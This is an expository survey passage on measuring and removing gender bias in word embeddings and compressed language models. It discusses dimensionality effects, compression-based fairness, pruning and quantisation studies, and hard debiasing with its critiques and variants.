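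In *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) trained word2vec vectors of several lengths on 23,000 Wikipedia articles and measured the direct bias of a list of professions. Direct bias fell steeply as the vectors got longer, and it also fell in the GloVe embeddings that Stanford University publishes in several lengths. The cosines between arbitrary pairs of words fell as well, and Mirzaev and colleagues think this property of cosine similarity explains the trend, so the lower scores may not mean that longer vectors are fairer. The length of the vectors affected direct bias more than the choice of text did, and in one case it changed which of two texts, Twitter or Wikipedia, appeared more biased.

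It would be fairer to compare each score with the chance level for its vector length. A 50-number embedding would need a direct bias of about 0.20 to exceed chance by the same ratio as the 300-number Google News embedding does at 0.08. Mirzaev and colleagues also called for research into whether long vectors that appear unbiased regain measurable bias when projected into fewer dimensions.

This problem affects WEAT's effect size less, because the effect size does not depend on the scale of the associations. In *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, Rai and Awekar (2024) trained word2vec and fastText vectors on a November 2022 copy of English Wikipedia at seven sizes (20, 50, 100, 200, 300, 500 and 1,000 dimensions) and ran eight WEAT tests at each size. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the score over the seven sizes, and the correlation r between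 score and size.

| Test | word2vec mean (SD) | word2vec r | fastText mean (SD) | fastText r |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.12 (0.55) | −0.85 | 0.65 (0.12) | −0.63 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasantness | 1.52 (0.23) | −0.63 | 0.45 (0.14) | 0.84 |
| European and African American names, pleasantness | 0.76 (0.33) | −0.61 | −0.01 (0.12) | 0.14 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.85 (0.04) | −0.84 | −0.49 (0.30) | −0.50 |
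| Mathematics and arts, gender | 1.40 (0.49) | −0.62 | −0.19 (0.18) | −0.40 |
| Science and arts, gender | 1.26 (0.36) | −0.56 | −0.18 (0.27) | 0.43 |
| Mental and physical disease, permanence | 1.55 (0.11) | 0.25 | −0.15 (0.24) | 0.58 |
| Young and old people's names, pleasantness | −0.02 (0.39) | 0.07 | 0.31 (0.29) | 0.00 |

Rai and Awekar conclude that bias varies considerably with size but in no uniform direction. For word2vec, six of the eight correlations between vector length and bias score are negative, including all three for gender. Shorter vectors therefore tended to score higher, the opposite of what the argument from compression predicts. The fastText correlations are harder to interpret because several of the mean scores are negative. In the career and family test, for example, longer vectors tended to have lower scores, but because the scores were already below zero, lower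 meant further from neutral.

These trends are weak evidence. With only seven sizes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to reach conventional significance, and three of the sixteen do. The career and family score for word2vec hardly changed, but at 1.85 it was already close to the maximum of 2. (Rai and Awekar give the range of their scores as −1 to 1, but this must be an error because their table contains 1.85.) Scores also vary between training runs of the same algorithm. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) compared three embeddings trained with each of several algorithms and found that WEAT results varied most for word2vec and least for fastText. Some of the variation that Rai and Awekar found between sizes may therefore be variation between runs.

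Rai and Awekar trained static vectors of each size from scratch rather than compressing finished ones, and they did not test GloVe. They also compared published versions of BERT whose vectors have 128 to 1,024 numbers. The smaller versions again tended to score higher on the three gender tests, but the versions also differ in their number of layers.

### Squeezing data through a narrow code

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2021), in *Fair Representations by Compression*, give a mathematical version of the argument. An encoder turns a person's data into a short code, and a decoder tries to rebuild the data from that code. The decoder also receives the sensitive attribute, such as the person's sex, separately. An encoder limited to a short code should therefore leave the attribute out, because the decoder already has it.

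The proof uses mutual information, written I(A, B), which is the number of bits that knowing A saves in describing B. The encoder sees only X, so once X is known, S adds no information about the code. This and the standard rules for mutual information give

I(Z, S) = I(Z, X) − I(X, {Z, S}) + I(X, S)

The left-hand side is the information the code reveals about the sensitive attribute S. The first term on the right is the information the code contains about the data, the second is the information the code and S together give the decoder about the data, and the last does not depend on the code. If a shorter code lets the decoder rebuild the data equally well, each bit removed from the code reduces the information about S by one bit.

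Suppose the data record only each person's sex, S (woman or man), and job (nurse or engineer), and all four combinations are equally common. A code that stores both facts takes 2 bits and reveals 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 bit about sex. A code that stores only the job takes 1 bit and reveals 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 bits. The decoder can still rebuild everything because it receives the person's sex separately. Without that separate channel, the shorter code would lose half the data, and an encoder optimized for accurate reconstruction would have to keep sex in the code. The conclusion therefore does not extend to ordinary compression, in which the decoder has only the code.

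The result is less useful when sex and job are related. If 90 percent of the women are nurses and 90 percent of the men are engineers, a code that stores the job still takes 1 bit but now reveals 0.53 bits about sex. A shorter code records only whether the person's job is typical for their sex. It takes 0.47 bits on average and reveals nothing about sex, and a decoder that is also given the person's sex can work out the job. But a program that receives only this code cannot distinguish nurses from engineers. Making the code perfectly fair has removed the useful information along with the sensitive attribute. This matters for word vectors because their stereotypes also involve attributes related to gender.

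Gitiaux and Rangwala's method trains the encoder to minimise the reconstruction error plus β times the length of the code, so a larger β forces more compression. The code is a string of zeros and ones, and another network estimates its length by predicting each bit from the bits before it. The easier the bits are to predict, the fewer are needed to store the code.

They tested the method on four datasets, none of which contains words:

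- Artificial images of simple shapes, with the orientation of the shape as the sensitive attribute.
- Adults, with the education, work and income of 49,000 people.
- Compas, with the criminal records of 7,000 people.
- Heritage, with the medical records of 220,000 people.

For the datasets about people, the sensitive attribute combined gender with race or age. After training the encoder, Gitiaux and Rangwala trained one classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from the code and another to predict something useful, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

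Shorter codes made the sensitive attribute harder to predict on all four datasets, but also made the useful prediction somewhat less accurate. The trade-off was at least as good as that of methods that penalise the sensitive attribute directly. On Adults, raising β from 0 to 0.35 reduced a measure of how closely women cluster together by 30 percent, while a similar measure for income groups fell by only 8 percent. Results for a given code length varied more on Adults and Compas, which had small test sets. *SoFaiR* (2022) later introduced a single encoder with an adjustable code length, which removed the need for a separate training run at each level of compression.

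Applying this to an embedding would require a value of S for every word. That is easy for *queen* and *sister*. For *nurse*, the label "neutral" would give the decoder no information about the word's female associations, so the encoder would have to use bits to encode them for the vector to be rebuilt. The position of *nurse* along the gender direction would work better as S, because the code could then leave that position out. But the method would then depend on the gender direction, as projection does, and would no longer be compression without gender labels.

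The output would also be a problem, because programs that use word vectors need lists of numbers. The decoder would have to turn each code back into a vector, probably with the same neutral value of S for every word. Probes and a similarity test such as WordSim-353 could then measure what information remained. The coding-rate method that Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi apply to GloVe also uses ideas from the theory of data compression, but it uses gender labels directly.

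### Compressing the model that reads the vectors

*Compressed models for co-reference resolution* (Ioannides, Jadhav and colleagues, 2023) combines model compression with debiased GloVe vectors. Coreference resolution means deciding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing, such as which noun a pronoun stands for. Projection and a related method debias the vectors, and only the model that reads them is compressed. The experiment shows how compression and debiasing combine, but it does not test whether compressing vectors removes bias.

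Ioannides and colleagues started with two GloVe embeddings, one with 300 numbers per word, trained on 840 billion words, and one with 50. They applied two methods to each. HardWEAT takes the same two steps as hard debiasing. SoftWEAT removes less. It looks for a matrix T that minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

where W contains all the word vectors, N the neutral ones and B the gender directions. The first term keeps the dot products between words close to their old values, and the second shrinks the dot products between neutral words and the gender directions. The setting λ determines how much the second term counts, and here it was 0.5.

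SoftWEAT lowered the WEAT score of the 300-dimensional vectors from 0.40 to 0.21, and HardWEAT lowered it to 0.00. For the 50-dimensional vectors, SoftWEAT lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.36, and HardWEAT again lowered it to 0.00. Because these scores are sums of associations rather than effect sizes, the 50-dimensional vectors may start higher because cosines are normally larger in fewer dimensions.

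The coreference model used both embeddings. Ioannides and colleagues left the GloVe vectors unchanged and pruned the model by setting its smallest weights to zero. A low threshold removed about 7 percent of the weights, and a higher one removed 33 percent.

They measured bias with WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. One example is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." *He* refers to the physician, which fits the stereotype. A second version replaces *he* with *she*. A model that relies on stereotypes will do better on the first version. In type 1 sentences like this one, only the meaning shows who the pronoun refers to, while in type 2 sentences the grammar is enough. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on sentences that fit the stereotype (pro) and sentences that contradict it (anti), using Ioannides and colleagues'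 labels.

| Vectors | Weights pruned | Type 1 pro / anti | Gap | Type 2 pro / anti | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | none | 65.7 / 34.6 | 31.1 | 84.8 / 73.0 | 11.8 |
| Original | 7% | 64.9 / 34.8 | 30.1 | 84.8 / 73.2 | 11.6 |
| Original | 33% | 63.6 / 29.0 | 34.6 | 83.8 / 74.0 | 9.8 |
| SoftWEAT | none | 49.2 / 35.9 | 13.3 | 68.4 / 67.7 | 0.7 |
| SoftWEAT | 7% | 63.9 / 35.9 | 28.0 | 86.4 / 75.8 | 10.6 |
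| SoftWEAT | 33% | 61.6 / 30.6 | 31.0 | 84.8 / 75.8 | 9.0 |
| HardWEAT | none | 64.1 / 46.2 | 17.9 | 86.6 / 75.3 | 11.3 |
| HardWEAT | 7% | 44.9 / 44.9 | 0.0 | 68.2 / 68.2 | 0.0 |
| HardWEAT | 33% | 42.2 / 42.2 | 0.0 | 69.7 / 69.7 | 0.0 |

The first three rows show the effect of pruning alone. Light pruning changed almost nothing. Heavier pruning widened the type 1 gap from 31.1 to 34.6 points and narrowed the type 2 gap from 11.8 to 9.8. Ioannides and colleagues conclude that heavier pruning can reduce bias on sentences that contradict the stereotype, but only the type 2 results support this. Accuracy on such sentences rose by one point for type 2 and fell by more than five points for type 1. Even if all the sentences were used, each percentage would be based on about 790 of them and have a standard error of one to two points, so neither change in the gap is strong evidence.

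The rows for debiased vectors are inconsistent. Pruning 7 percent of the weights hardly affected the model with the original vectors, yet it appears to lower accuracy on type 1 pro sentences from 64.1 to 44.9 with HardWEAT vectors and raise it from 49.2 to 63.9 with SoftWEAT vectors. If the HardWEAT and SoftWEAT labels were swapped in either the pruned or the unpruned results, that would explain the changes. A swap would also fit both type 2 columns, but not the type 1 anti column, where the pruned and unpruned results match under the current labels. No single correction reconciles all the numbers, so the experiment cannot show which debiasing method works better in a pruned model.

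After pruning, one of the two debiased embeddings closed the gap completely and the other barely changed it. The paired sentences differ only in the gender of the pronoun, so a model that cannot distinguish *he* from *she* would give the same answers to both versions and have a gap of zero. Accuracy on the pro sentences also fell by 14 to 21 points. The unpruned results are easier to compare with other work. Wang and colleagues trained a similar coreference model with GloVe vectors and found that hard debiasing reduced the type 1 gap from 29 to 20 points, close to the fall from 31 to 18 here.

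To check whether debiasing had made the vectors less useful, Ioannides and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate true information from misinformation in 4,573 tweets about COVID-19. Accuracy was 76.8 percent with the original vectors and between 74.2 and 74.8 percent with the debiased ones. They did not prune this classifier.

### Pruned and quantised language models

Much more research exists on compressing language models. Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one.

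Some early studies found less bias after compression. *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias* (2023) reports that storing BERT's weights in 8 bits reduced its gender stereotype score from 60.3 to 57.0 percent on StereoSet, a test in which 50 percent means no preference for stereotypes. But the model's general language score also fell, from 84.2 to 81.2. A model that chose answers at random would also score 50 percent on the stereotype measure, so a score closer to 50 can result from damage to the model.

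Xu and Hu found that smaller, distilled versions of GPT-2 produced less toxic text and made fewer stereotyped choices on WinoBias, although StereoSet showed no clear trend. The smaller versions were also worse at predicting text, which Xu and Hu acknowledge could explain the results. They also pruned GPT-2 but did not test the pruned models for bias.

More recent results are mixed. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found more stereotyping after quantisation but less toxicity. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that an average stereotype score rose from 0.175 to 0.242 when models were quantised from 16 bits per weight to 3. The compressed models also chose "unknown" less often when a question did not give enough information to answer it.

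Average scores can hide much of the change that compression causes. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared 10 models with 50 quantised versions on 13 bias datasets. Up to 21 percent of responses switched between biased and unbiased, even where the overall score showed no significant change. Within a single model, bias worsened by up to 18.6 percent for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1 percent for others. Responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change when the original model was uncertain than when it was confident, and 4-bit weights caused 4 to 6 times as many changes as 8-bit weights. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern for accuracy in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026). Under quantisation, 5 to 13.6 percent of answers switched between correct and incorrect, while overall accuracy fell by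 less than 2 percent.

How pruning affects bias depends on the test and on how the weights to remove are chosen. In *Debias-SparseGPT*, Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on questions whose correct answer was "not stated". On the UnQover question set, the full model answered 30.1 percent correctly. Removing the smallest weights lowered this to 17.9 percent, while Wanda, a method that also considers the size of each weight's inputs, raised it to 42.0 percent. On another set, BBQ, the model pruned with Wanda scored 68.2 percent, below the full model's 76.4 percent.

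Proskurina and colleagues then added information about bias to the pruning procedure. An existing method, SparseGPT, selects weights to remove and adjusts the rest so that each layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible. Their version also uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as women or men, and tries to preserve the difference between the two outputs. Accuracy rose from 35.6 percent with ordinary SparseGPT to 60.5 percent on UnQover, and from 67.1 to 70.7 percent on BBQ. The UnQover result is better than the method's design would predict, because preserving the original differences should keep a pruned model about as biased as the full one, yet this model answered correctly twice as often as the full one. The sentence pairs also specify which groups to compare, so this form of compression relies on gender labels.

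## Removing a single gender direction

The simplest way to debias an embedding is to project its word vectors off the gender direction g. Bolukbasi and colleagues included this step in a fuller method they call hard debiasing, which many later methods extend or try to repair. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for fairness in language processing, still includes projection and describes the space to be removed as usually one-dimensional.

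### Hard debiasing

Hard debiasing has three steps. The first takes the ten gendered word pairs, subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its words, and finds g by principal component analysis of the resulting vectors. Running the analysis on the ten differences (*she* − *he* and so on) instead would remove what the pairs have in common, because standard software subtracts the average of its input.

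The second step neutralises every word on a list of neutral words. The program removes the part along g and rescales the rest to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / |w − (w · g)g|

The third step equalises pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*. A neutralised word can still be closer to one of them, because the two also differ in directions other than g. The program takes the midpoint μ of the pair, removes its gender component to get ν = μ − (μ · g)g, and replaces the two words with

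e′ = ν ± √(1 − |ν|²) g

One word in the pair gets the plus sign and the other the minus sign, depending on which side of the midpoint each was on. The new vectors have length 1 and differ only along g. Neutralised words have no component along g, so each is now equally close to both words in the pair.

Suppose each vector has three numbers and the first is the gender coordinate, which is negative for female words. Let *nurse* be (−0.4, 0.6, 0.69). Neutralising gives (0, 0.66, 0.75). If *grandmother* is (−0.3, 0.6, 0.74) and *grandfather* is (0.5, 0.4, 0.76), the neutralised *nurse* still has a cosine of 0.95 with *grandmother* and 0.84 with *grandfather*. Their midpoint without its gender component is (0, 0.5, 0.75), so equalising moves *grandmother* to (−0.43, 0.5, 0.75) and *grandfather* to (0.43, 0.5, 0.75). *Nurse* now has a cosine of 0.89 with both.

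Equalising also removes differences that have nothing to do with stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "grandfather" can be a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", while "grandmother" is not used this way. A language model using equalised embeddings would lose this distinction.

### Choosing the neutral words

The result depends heavily on which words the program neutralises. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a classifier to extend their hand-checked list of gendered words to the full vocabulary, and neutralised everything else. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found that the extended list includes *wolf cub* and *Au Lait* but not *godfather*. They used this list to apply hard debiasing to word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, then counted which strongly gendered analogies survived. The method is meant to remove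 stereotyped analogies and keep appropriate ones, but 80 percent of the stereotyped analogies survived and only 16.5 percent of the appropriate ones.

Their alternative needs no list of neutral words. It computes one direction from pairs that define gender, such as *man* and *woman*, and another from stereotyped pairs, such as *doctor* and *midwife*. A word loses its gender component only if its vector points further along the stereotype direction than along the gender direction. This rule preserved 94.9 percent of the appropriate analogies and 36.7 percent of the stereotyped ones. The projection was the same in both cases, so only the choice of words made the difference. Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, also object to training the classifier on biased vectors. They look words up in dictionaries instead, and leave a word unchanged if more than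 half of the dictionaries define it with a term such as *woman* or *boy*.

### What the crowd workers found

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested hard debiasing by having a program generate analogies. It searched for pairs of fairly similar words whose difference pointed in nearly the same direction as *she* − *he*, and ten American crowd workers judged each of the best 150 pairs. In the original embedding, 19 percent of the pairs, such as *midwife* and *doctor* or *sewing* and *carpentry*, reflected a gender stereotype according to a majority of the workers. After hard debiasing, 6 percent did, and the number of appropriate pairs, such as *queen* and *king*, stayed about the same. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to ..." changed from *nurse* to *physician*.

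The paper defines a majority as five or more workers, but its published ratings match these percentages only if a majority means six or more. With five, the number of stereotyped pairs falls from 38 to 13 instead of from 29 to 9, so the improvement is large either way.

However, the method's design makes much of this improvement inevitable. After equalising, *she* − *he* lies entirely along g. The difference between two neutralised words has no component along g, so such a pair scores zero and cannot reach the top 150, however stereotyped it is. Every pair that appears must therefore include at least one word from the gendered list. All nine pairs that six or more workers still called stereotyped do, such as *hostess* and *bartender*, or *ballerina* and *dancer*. The program also now offered *elephant* and *lion* because *lion* is on the list. The crowd test therefore shows that hard debiasing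 removes the component along g, but provides little evidence about stereotyped associations among the neutral words.

The vectors lost very little of their general usefulness. Their correlation with human ratings on WordSim-353 fell from 54.5 to 54.1 (where 100 is perfect), and their accuracy on a standard set of analogies stayed at 57.0 percent.

### Soft debiasing

Soft debiasing replaces the second and third steps with a compromise between preserving words' dot products with one another and shrinking neutral words' dot products with g. It minimises the same expression as SoftWEAT, one of the methods tested with the pruned coreference model. Bolukbasi and colleagues set λ, the weight given to the shrinking, to 0.2. As λ grows, the result approaches full projection of the neutral words.

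With 400,000 words, the table of dot products would have 160 billion entries. A singular value decomposition, which rewrites the embedding in terms of its independent directions, reduces the problem to a 300-by-300 table.

Soft debiasing removed fewer stereotyped analogies than hard debiasing did. One reason may be that it measures its first aim with a sum over all pairs of words and its second with a sum over single words. The same λ therefore has a weaker effect in a larger vocabulary, and a value that works for one embedding may do almost nothing for another. *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) lets users directly set the strength of hard debiasing for each group of words.

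### Projecting every word

Dev and Phillips dropped both the word list and the equalising step. They projected every word in the vocabulary off g, including *king* and *queen*, and did not rescale the results. For comparison, they tried subtraction, w′ = w − g, which shifts all words by the same amount. The table shows their results for GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. Their Embedding Quality Test measures how often the embedding completes analogies such as "man is to woman as doctor is to ..." with a synonym or plural of *doctor*. Higher scores are better on every test except WEAT.

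| Test | GloVe | Hard debiasing | Subtraction | Projection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Embedding Coherence Test | 0.798 | 0.917 | 0.963 | 0.996 |
| Embedding Quality Test | 0.128 | 0.145 | 0.268 | 0.283 |
| WEAT, career and family | 1.623 | 1.221 | 1.427 | 1.233 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.637 | 0.537 | 0.627 | 0.627 |
| SimLex-999 (word similarity) | 0.324 | 0.314 | 0.302 | 0.321 |
| General analogies | 0.623 | 0.561 | 0.538 | 0.565 |

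Dev and Phillips conclude that plain projection debiases better than hard debiasing. The two methods score equally on WEAT, so the conclusion depends on the coherence and quality tests, and the results for subtraction cast doubt on both tests. Subtracting the same vector from every word leaves the distance between any two words unchanged, so stereotyped groups stay as far apart as before. Yet subtraction more than doubled the quality score and brought the coherence score close to 1. Evidently, both tests measure changes in cosines caused by shifting the whole embedding, as well as the removal of gender.

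The low scores for hard debiasing may also come from the equalising step. The original formula uses a pair's own midpoint, but the one Dev and Phillips give uses the offset between that midpoint and the average of all pairs, which would discard most of what *grandmother* and *grandfather* mean. If their program followed this formula, that would help explain why they found a large drop on WordSim-353 when Bolukbasi and colleagues, like Ding and colleagues, found almost none.

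Projecting every word is simpler and avoids errors in the word list, but it also removes gender from words that should carry it, so *he* and *she* become near-synonyms. *OSCaR* (2020) objects that projection also changes the association between *pregnant* and words like *mother*, which a program may need to work out who a pronoun refers to. The loss on general analogies is small. Wang and colleagues found that GloVe's accuracy on questions about meaning fell from 80.5 to 80.3 percent when they spared the gendered words and to 78.6 percent when they projected all words. Dev and Phillips also tried three variants that remove only part of the gender component from some words. These recovered up to 0.006 on general analogies and otherwise scored about the same.

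### Why stereotyped words stay together

Whichever words it covers, projection is limited because it leaves in place other coordinates that can correlate with gender. In a small example, *nurse* is again at (−0.4, 0.6, 0.69), *receptionist* is at (−0.5, 0.6, 0.62) and *captain* is at (0.4, −0.6, 0.69). The first coordinate is gender. The second might represent how often a word occurs in passages about care and service, which correlates with gender in this example. The table shows the cosines before and after projection sets the first coordinate to zero.

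| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| *Nurse* and *receptionist* | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| *Nurse* and *captain* | −0.04 | 0.14 |

No word leans towards *she* or *he* any more, but *nurse* and *receptionist* are still close together and *captain* is still far from both. A program can still sort the words into the same two groups using the second coordinate.

Real gender components are much smaller than in this example, so projection changes even less. Before rescaling, it changes the dot product of two words w and v by the product of their gender components:

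w′ · v′ = w · v − (w · g)(v · g)

The average occupation word in the Google News embedding has a gender component of about 0.08 in absolute value. For two such words, the product of these components is about 0.0064, which hardly affects their similarity.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much of the grouping survives. They used the hard-debiased Google News vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had published and excluded words gendered by definition. They labelled the remaining words by their original position between *he* and *she*, and then ran four main tests:

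- Clustering. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and had a standard program, k-means, divide them into two clusters without seeing the labels.
- Classification. They trained a non-linear support vector machine to predict the labels of the 5,000 most biased words, the probe test that Ding and colleagues also used.
- Neighbours. For each word in the vocabulary, they correlated the share of male-biased words among its nearest neighbours with its original bias.
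- Professions. They repeated the neighbour test for a list of occupations.

| Test | Before | After hard debiasing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Classification accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 |

Guessing would give 50 percent in the first two tests. Associations with first names also remained significant in WEAT, with p-values of 0 for career and family words, 0.00016 for mathematics and arts, and 0.0467 for science and arts. GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe that confines gender to one coordinate during training, did no better on classification. Accuracy fell only from 98.65 to 96.53 percent. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that both methods mostly hide bias instead of removing it.

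They also argue that the surviving groups matter more than the associations with *he* and *she*. Job applications may contain no pronouns, but a program that screens them can learn from past decisions to favor some male-associated words. It can then favor other words in the same group, and hard debiasing does not prevent this.

Their evidence that the old labels remain recoverable is strong, and Ding and colleagues later found the same for GloVe. It is less clear that everything recovered is a stereotype. The female-biased words included *bra*, *breastfeeding*, *petite*, *burqa* and *sew*, and the male-biased words included *rookie*, *training camp*, *journeyman*, *teammates* and *knee surgery*. Many of these words belong to topics, such as clothing and sport, that a clustering program would probably separate even if nobody associated them with gender. One stated aim of Bolukbasi and colleagues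 was to keep meaningful associations within groups such as fashion words or football words. That aim conflicts with a clustering accuracy of 50 percent, because if the words in each group stay together, anyone who knows which topic goes with which gender can recover the labels.

### What projection does guarantee

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that projection works perfectly in a limited sense. GloVe fits the dot product of a word vector w and a context vector c to the logarithm of a co-occurrence count. Suppose that the fit is exact and that every context vector is the same multiple λ of the corresponding word vector. Then

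w · (c_she − c_he) = λ w · (she − he)

Projecting w off the difference *she* − *he* makes the right-hand side zero, so the left-hand side is also zero. The projected vector is what training would have produced from a text in which w was equally associated with *she* and *he*.

The theorem covers only the pairs that define the projection, so it does not apply to others, such as *policewoman* and *policeman*. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster the words. Extending the theorem to ten pairs requires removing the whole subspace that their difference vectors span, which can have up to ten dimensions, while hard debiasing removes only one direction. The vectors must also keep their original lengths, because the theorem's relation between vectors and counts no longer holds if rescaling comes before the projection.

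In the imagined text, *nurse* is equally associated with *she* and *he*, but it can still occur next to *midwife* and *matron*, two of the words that contributed most to *nurse*'s association with women in Rekabsaz and colleagues' analysis of Wikipedia. Training on such a text would again place *nurse* near words that stereotypes link to women.

### Removing a frequency component first

One reply to Gonen and Goldberg is that projection would work better with a cleaner estimate of the gender direction. Wang and colleagues argue that word frequency distorts this estimate. They duplicated sentences containing *boy* in a training text, retrained GloVe and measured how the differences between paired words changed. The length of *boy* − *girl* changed by 5.8 percent and that of *man* − *woman* by only 1.8 percent, although the meaning of *boy* had not changed.

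Their method, Double-Hard Debias, removes a second direction before the gender direction. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the average vector from all words and compute the principal components.
2. Remove one component, apply hard debiasing, and use k-means to cluster the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words.
3. Repeat this for each of the other components, always starting from the original vectors.
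4. Permanently remove the component whose removal gave the lowest clustering accuracy, then apply hard debiasing.

This procedure selected the second component for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec. The table gives clustering accuracy for the top 500 words of each gender and WEAT effect sizes for two sets of words.

| Vectors | Clustering accuracy | WEAT, career and family | WEAT, science and arts |
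|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GloVe | 100.0% | 1.81 | 0.88 |
| GloVe, hard debiasing | 62.1% | 1.55 | 0.16 |
| GloVe, Double-Hard Debias | 55.5% | 1.53 | 0.15 |
| word2vec | 99.3% | 1.89 | 1.57 |
| word2vec, hard debiasing | 74.3% | 1.80 | 0.83 |
| word2vec, Double-Hard Debias | 52.3% | 1.73 | 0.68 |

The method chooses its component by running the same clustering test on the same 1,000 words, 500 of each gender, so the low clustering scores are partly a product of that selection. They are a less complete answer to Gonen and Goldberg than they appear. Clustering accuracy also fell for the top 100 and top 1,000 words of each gender, but these sets overlap with the 500, and accuracy for the top 100 in word2vec was still 71 percent. WEAT scores, which were not used in the selection, barely changed on GloVe. Wang and colleagues did not train a classifier on the debiased vectors, so one might still recover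 the gender labels.

The link with frequency is also uncertain. The experiment with *boy* shows that frequency affects the estimate of g, but the procedure selects a component by its effect on gender clusters, without measuring frequency, so it could just as well have found a second direction related to gender. Accuracy on general analogies fell only slightly for GloVe, from 70.8 to 70.4 percent. In four tests of sorting words into categories such as food and animals, Double-Hard Debias scored 3 to 7 points lower than hard debiasing.

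Hard debiasing alone also did much better in Wang and colleagues' study than in Gonen and Goldberg's, with a clustering accuracy for word2vec of 74.3 percent rather than 92.5. Wang and colleagues ranked the most biased words by cosine and did not rescale the vectors to length 1, which may account for some of the gap. Because the same method gave such different results, a single clustering figure is weak evidence of how much bias remains.

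### Taking the direction from the clusters

In *MDR Cluster-Debias*, Du and Joseph (2020) propose two explanations for why groups of stereotyped words remain after hard debiasing. Hard debiasing may remove a different direction from the one along which these words are spread out. The words may also lie on a curved surface, so that removing any single direction can't separate them from their gender associations.

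Their method addresses both. It first fits a model of the curved surface to 1,000 words of medium frequency and uses the model to give every word a new, flatter position. It then collects 2,000 words, the 1,000 nearest neighbours of *he* and the 1,000 nearest neighbours of *she*, finds their first principal component and projects all words off it. The direction therefore comes from the stereotyped words themselves instead of from pairs like *mother* and *father*. Du and Joseph tested the parts separately and together on GloVe vectors:

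| Method | Clustering accuracy | Classification accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| New positions only | 100% | 99% |
| New positions, then hard debiasing | 91.5% | 86% |
| Projection off the cluster direction only | 53% | 80% |
| New positions, then projection off the cluster direction | 55.6% | 51.8% |

The low clustering scores are unsurprising, because the method removes the direction along which the two groups spread out most. The classification score of 51.8 percent is better evidence, since a non-linear classifier could have used any other pattern in the vectors and did hardly better than guessing. This result required both parts of the method. The WEAT for career and family words still showed a significant association (p = 0.00015), so vectors that this classifier can barely tell apart can still fail another test.

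Du and Joseph also report a serious loss of other information. A program trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative was 80.9 percent accurate with GloVe but only 68.5 percent accurate with the debiased vectors, although a second collection of reviews showed little change. Word similarity tests did not reveal this loss, since the average correlation with human ratings rose from 56.2 to 60.2. The gain in fairness was modest. The gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences in a coreference test fell from 20.5 to 13.9 points, but hard debiasing alone had already reduced it to 14.4.

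Kumar and colleagues addressed the same problem with RAN-Debias, a method that adjusts each neutral word separately. It pushes the word away from neighbours that seem to be close because of gender, keeps it near its original position and reduces its component along g. It identifies these neighbours by their gender share β, the fraction of a similarity that disappears when both words are projected off g. By the researchers' measure, the method leaves at least 42 percent fewer such neighbours than the best earlier method. But β detects only similarity that comes from the words' components along g. In the three-number example, the cosine of *nurse* and *receptionist* rises slightly after projection, so β is about −0.01 and the method would not treat them as suspect, even though they are linked in the way Gonen and Goldberg describe.

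### Is the gender subspace curved?

*Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (Vargas and Cotterell, 2020) tests whether a straight direction is enough to describe gender or whether a curved surface is needed. It adapts hard debiasing to use kernels, which are functions that compare two vectors as if each had first been mapped into a much larger space. A straight direction in the larger space corresponds to a curved surface in the original one, so the method can remove non-linear patterns.

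Kernel-based correction did no better than linear projection. A non-linear classifier recovered gender from unmodified GloVe vectors with 97.8 percent accuracy, from linearly projected vectors with 75.7 percent, and from vectors corrected with two common kernels with about 75 percent. A third kernel left accuracy at 91.4 percent. For word2vec, linear projection reduced accuracy from 97.4 to 70.2 percent, and every kernel did slightly worse. WEAT scores were also similar for linear projection and the two common kernels.

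Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace captures gender bias well, but their results support only the weaker claim that these kernels capture no more of it than a straight direction does. An accuracy of 70 to 76 percent shows that much of the bias remains after either kind of removal. They acknowledge that another non-linear method might work better. Du and Joseph's classification result suggests that one can, though Du and Joseph also changed where the direction came from.

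### How many directions hold the bias?

All of these methods assume that bias is low-dimensional, meaning that most of it lies in one or a few directions. Kresin and colleagues examined this assumption in June 2026 on GloVe, word2vec and fastText. They computed the principal components of the differences between paired words such as *he* and *she*, then removed the first component, the first two and so on, measuring the effect each time. They also removed each component on its own.

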